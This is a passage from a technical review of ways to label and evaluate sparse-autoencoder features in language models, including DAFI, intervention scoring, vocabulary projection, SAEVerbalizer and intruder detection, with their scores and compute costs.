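In the study of reasoning features, Gemini told "planning an answer" apart from "First, I need to" by writing sentences about apples and car tires. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of experiment into a general procedure. Its system, DAFI, is an agent, a language model that runs tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next step. For each feature, DAFI writes a label for the text that activates the feature, another for the feature's effect on the output, and a short account of how the two are connected. It tests all three, revises any that fail, and repeats this for up to ten rounds.

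To test the first label, a language model writes a set of prompts P that fit it and a set of boundary prompts B that are close in meaning but fall outside it. The score combines two shares:

`Act = share of P on which the activation is above a threshold τ`

`Bnd = share of B on which it is not`

`Input score = 2 · Act · Bnd / (Act + Bnd)`

Act falls when a label is too broad. If the label is "stop" but the feature fires only after "don't", most of the sentences in P won't activate it. A label that is too narrow lowers Bnd. If the label is "chess" but the feature fires on all board games, boundary prompts about backgammon will activate it. A few of these prompts can show whether the feature is specific to chess, which twenty top examples about chess cannot.

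On 250 features from autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, revision raised the average Act from 0.87 to 0.94 and the average Bnd from 0.80 to 0.93. On 100 features, DAFI had an input score of 91.4% and SAGE, an earlier agent that refines only the label for the inputs, had 78.3%. DAFI revises its labels against this score and keeps its best round, so part of its lead may come from fitting the test.

The score also ignores how often the feature fires on ordinary text. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one feature in layer 18 are mostly firings on the English word "the". DAFI ran the model on every token in its vocabulary and found 22 that activate the feature, including the Italian words "nella" and "nel" ("in the"), none of which appear in the 45 examples. This suggests that the feature has to do with "in the" in several languages. But the label "Italian prepositional articles" got a perfect score on both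 Act and Bnd, although it fits almost none of the firings that Neuronpedia found. Either the boundary prompts did not include the right English text, or the activations on it were below the threshold.

DAFI's repair rules may encourage this. When Act is low, the suggested repair is to narrow the label to the observed tokens, and when Bnd is low, it is to add explicit exclusions. The chess case needs a wider label, which neither repair provides. DAFI is therefore a good remedy for the first of Tan's flaws, the difficulty of choosing between hypotheses, but it needs a further check on typical firings to address the second, that top examples may be unlike the rest.

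Testing the whole vocabulary can find things that a corpus search misses. One feature did not activate on any of the roughly 256,000 tokens when they came straight after the marker that opens a text, but after the word "Despite" it activated on 39 of them, including "soundness" and "flawless". On average, though, labels that started from the vocabulary scored 72.7% before revision and 88.5% after, while labels that started from Neuronpedia's examples scored 82.1% and 91.4%.

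### What the feature does to the output

The "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9b was hard to describe by its inputs and easy to describe by the words it promotes. Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring for such features:

1. Sample 40 contexts on which the feature fires, equally from five bands of activation strength, and cut each one off at the first token where the feature fires.
2. For ten of them, raise the feature's activation at that token and list the next tokens whose probability rises most. An explainer writes a label from these lists.
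3. For the other 30, let the model write up to eight more tokens, once with the feature raised and once without.
4. Have a scorer measure how much more probable the label is after the altered text than after the ordinary text.

The score is the average of this difference:

`S = E[ log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | ordinary text) ]`

If a label such as "reputation" has a probability of 2% after the altered text and 0.5% after the ordinary text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4, to the score. Boosting a feature strongly enough could make the model repeat a single word, which would be trivial to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each feature's boost until it changes the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

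In layer 32, labels for real features scored higher than the same labels shuffled among features, and higher than labels for a random autoencoder. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with poor input labels were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. Early layers showed little correlation because their features all had small intervention scores.

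Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two cheaper sources of evidence, neither of which needs a text on which the feature fires. The first, vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token:

`w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)`

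The explainer labels the feature using the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. The second method, token change, runs the model on 32 random passages with and without the feature set to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

They then tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of text, which the model had written while a different feature was amplified for each set, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for two groups of autoencoder features, one from the model's running internal state in GPT-2 small and one from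 the MLP layers (the blocks that contain the neurons) of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Evidence for the label | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test | Llama, input test | Llama, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 44.4 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 49.6 |
| Vocabulary projection | 23.7 | 42.8 | 20.2 | 48.2 |
| Token change | 25.4 | 43.4 | 25.4 | 53.1 |
| Top examples and projection | 59.6 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 45.8 |
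| Top examples and token change | 58.8 | 47.2 | 65.8 | 48.9 |

The input test is lenient, because a label can pass with only one activating sentence out of five, as long as the unrelated sentences don't activate the feature. Even so, more than half of the GPT-2 labels from top examples failed. Labels from output evidence alone did much worse, but adding output evidence to the top examples raised the pass rate by 6 to 15 points. The output evidence may help the explainer choose between labels that fit the same examples, as the promoted tokens "illustrating" and "demonstrating" did for the "example" feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead suggest that the combined labels did better because they are longer, which gives the language model more chances to write a sentence containing an activating token.

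Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that labels from output evidence generally beat those from top examples on the output test, sometimes by a wide margin. In these two groups, though, most differences are within the margin of error of two to three points. The advantage was clearer for features of Gemma 2's residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy.

Input and output labels often describe different things. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, so it seems to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Liu and colleagues compared the two labels for 215 features whose input and output labels had both passed their tests. The labels expressed the same concept for 29% of the features. For 64% they were different but related, as with a feature that fires on tourism and promotes "Malibu",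 "Kauai" and "Puglia". For the other 7% they had no clear connection, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These categories are imprecise, since two researchers who independently sorted 40 features agreed on 70% of them.

A label based on a feature's effect on the model's outputs describes something different from a label based on its top examples, so it does not correct that label. The output-based label is more useful to somebody who wants to change the model's behaviour by amplifying the feature. However, it describes the amplified feature, and a typical weak firing may have a much smaller effect, or none that a reader would notice.

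A feature's effect on the model's output can also help to find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features of Gemma 2 2B that never fired on Neuronpedia's corpus and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features, mostly with a single token after the beginning-of-sequence token. These features can therefore fire, but one-word texts are unusual, and the word may not be what activates them in ordinary use.

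### Reading the feature's direction

*SAEVerbalizer* removes the examples from the labelling step altogether. It adds a feature's decoder direction d to a language model's internal state while the model reads a fixed request for a label:

`h′ = h + α n d / ‖d‖`

Here h is the state at one token of the request, n is the average length of such states, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The layers after this point learn to output a label. Without training, labels from the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's for about 2% of features. Agreement rose to 36% after training on 1,500 labelled features and to 52% after 48,000. These figures are for an early layer, and agreement was only 27% in a late one.

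The training labels come from Neuronpedia, where an explainer wrote them from top examples. A language model then filtered them for specificity and for how consistently the examples supported them. In the invented mixture where a rare concept B fills the top of the list, the label "B" would pass this filter because the top examples are consistent. The labels used to score the system come from the same source, so if the direction revealed the common concept A and the system reported it, the system would lose a point.

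Training on many imperfect labels can average out errors that go in different directions. But labels from top examples tend to be too narrow, so a model trained on them is likely to write narrow labels too. Even one of *SAEVerbalizer*'s apparent successes may be too narrow. It labels a feature "forever", which matches the most strongly activated word in all of the feature's top examples, while Neuronpedia labels the feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states". If the feature also fires weakly on "eternal", Neuronpedia's label is better, but the top examples can't show whether it does.

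Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyse features through the model's token embeddings and output matrix, without using examples or labels. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the embedding of every token to find the tokens that should activate it, and its decoder direction with the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma 2 9b has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top ten tokens.

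On average across layers, about a quarter of Gemma 2's features passed on the output side. This share depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass. A language model that judged the token lists without seeing the results mostly agreed with the classification (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). In Llama 3.1 8B, the input reading worked only in the first third of the layers and the output reading mainly in later ones. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features passed on either side, so the method is of little use in the middle of that model.

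Liu and Deng checked their output readings by switching features off. This changed the score of the feature's best token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features that fired at the same position. However, they ran this check on each feature's max-activating prompt, so the effect of a typical firing would be smaller. The comparison features were not necessarily near their own maximum, which may explain part of the gap.

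They also found features whose main effect is on attention, the mechanism by which one token draws information from others. Switching off one of these features usually changed the next layer's attention far more than switching off a matched feature. The median ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161 across the tests. A list of activating passages would not reveal this effect, however well it was sampled.

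Encoder weights might also help reveal absorption, which typical examples can't. In the invented example of absorption, the encoder row of the mathematics feature was p − c, where p is the direction for mathematics and c the one for algebra, so the feature didn't fire on algebra. Someone who read only the decoder direction, as *SAEVerbalizer* does, would see p and write "mathematics", but comparing the encoder row with the word "algebra" could reveal the gap. The idea would need testing, because real features are much less tidy and a word's embedding is a poor substitute for the model's state in later layers.

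### Judging the feature without a label

A label may score badly because the feature has no clear pattern or because the explainer missed it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tries to separate these cases with intruder detection. A judge sees five 32-token passages, four on which the feature fires and one, the intruder, on which it doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. The four come from the same activation decile. All five have some words highlighted, and those in the intruder are chosen at random. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

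The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, and were right 64% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest decile than for the strongest, but still clearly above chance, which is more evidence that weak firings are not just noise.

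The researchers also replaced the non-firing intruder with a passage from a different decile of the same feature. If weak and strong firings were alike, the judge (Llama 3.1 70b) would have to guess. Given four passages from the top decile and one from the bottom, it found the odd one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If it guessed whenever it couldn't see a difference, it saw one in about 39% of cases. This result, from 3,700 features, is direct evidence for Tan's second flaw, though in most cases the bottom-decile passage didn't stand out.

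With the deciles reversed, the judge did worse than chance, at about 13%. This is probably because weak firings have less in common with one another, so a strong firing among them would look like the clearest instance of the pattern rather than an intruder.

A version that takes less compute replaces the judge with a small model that turns passages into vectors, and checks whether a new firing passage lies closer to other firing passages than to non-firing ones. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.42, and at 0.78 after the researchers trained the small model for the task. Ordinary fuzzing, which needs a label, reached 0.77. So leaving out the label doesn't make the score agree much better with people, but it prevents a bad explainer from spoiling the result.

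Intruder detection produces no label, and its intruders are passages that activate other features, not hard negatives. For the feature that fires only on "don't stop", a judge who had noticed just the word "stop" would find nearly every intruder. A high score therefore shows that the activating passages have something in common, but not that anyone has identified exactly what they share.

### Decomposing all the activations

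Tan's own remedy in *Activation Pattern SVD* was to stop choosing examples. He starts from a table A with one row for each stretch of text, one column for each feature, and the feature's activation on the last token of the text in each cell. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits the table into

`A = U Σ V`

and keeps only the largest components. Each column of U is a prototype, a pattern of activation over all the texts, and the matching column of C = ΣV gives the recipe for rebuilding one feature from the prototypes. The hope is that a few prototypes are easier to interpret than thousands of features. Because the table includes every activation, Tan expects the problem of anomalous examples to largely disappear.

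Replacing the top examples with prototypes from the decomposition would probably reduce the bias toward strong activations but not remove it. The decomposition minimises squared error, so an activation of 10 counts a hundred times as much as an activation of 1. In the invented mixture, concept B accounts for 5% of the firings but 32% of the sum of squares. Outliers at the first token would have far more influence. Someone would still have to interpret each prototype, presumably by reading the texts where it is strongest.

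A commenter on the post raised a more basic objection. The technique works well when a few patterns explain most of a table, but a table of sparse activations is nearly all zeros, and there is no reason to expect such patterns in it. Suppose 1,000 features fire on entirely separate texts, each with the same total strength. Then all 1,000 components are equally large, and dropping any one loses a thousandth of the table. The decomposition could return the original features, which gains nothing, or any mixture of them, which would be unreadable. The commenter worried that U and V would be dense and very uninterpretable, and suggested using factors that are sparse or non-negative.

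Tan also conjectured that the distance between two features' columns in C approximates their Jaccard distance, which is the share of texts activating at least one of the features that activate only one. The conjecture fails in simple cases. If two features fire on the same 100 texts, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 10, their Jaccard distance is 0, but their columns are 90 apart. If two features each fire once with strength 1, on different texts, their Jaccard distance is 1, but their columns are only 1.4 apart. Replacing every positive activation with 1 and allowing for how often each feature fires would bring the two measures closer.

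Tan reports no tests of the method in the post and calls it computationally intensive. Tan suggests starting with two experiments, one to check whether prototypes are easier to interpret than features and one to compare the two distances on real data.

### What the alternatives cost

The costs range from a few matrix multiplications to hundreds of thousands of tokens per feature:

| Approach | Main cost | Firing examples it uses |
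|---|---|---|
| DAFI | 758,000 language-model tokens per feature | Optional, as a starting point |
| Intervention scoring | 10 prompts to label a feature, 30 pairs of continuations to test it | From five bands of strength |
| Token change | About 4,800 language-model tokens per feature | None |
| Vocabulary projection | One matrix multiplication, then one prompt per feature | None |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | One short prompt per feature, after training | Top examples, through its training labels |
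| Liu and Deng's weight reading | Matrix multiplications | None, except in its checks |
| Intruder detection | 50 to 100 prompts per feature | From all ten deciles |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that collecting top examples for all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and 390 times as much as token change, even with a small corpus of 25,000 passages.

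DAFI uses about 38 times as many tokens per feature as Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test. At the price per token implied by their estimate for that test, running DAFI on 100,000 features would cost about $26,000, compared with $676 for the fuzzing test. *The Model Organism Lottery* kept only up to 150 features per model, though, and refining that many labels would cost around $40. Testing the vocabulary is also better suited to short lists, because on Liu and colleagues' figures it processes less text than Neuronpedia's corpus scan only for up to about 50 features.

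Labels from most of the cheap methods still need to be checked against typical firings. Token change, vocabulary projection and weight readings identify words, but not how much of the text that activates a feature contains those words. *SAEVerbalizer* needs the check because its training labels came from top examples, and DAFI needs it because it tests its labels on text that a language model wrote. Scoring a finished label on 100 contexts where the feature fires, drawn from all ten activation deciles as Paulo and colleagues do, would measure the label's recall for less than a cent per feature.
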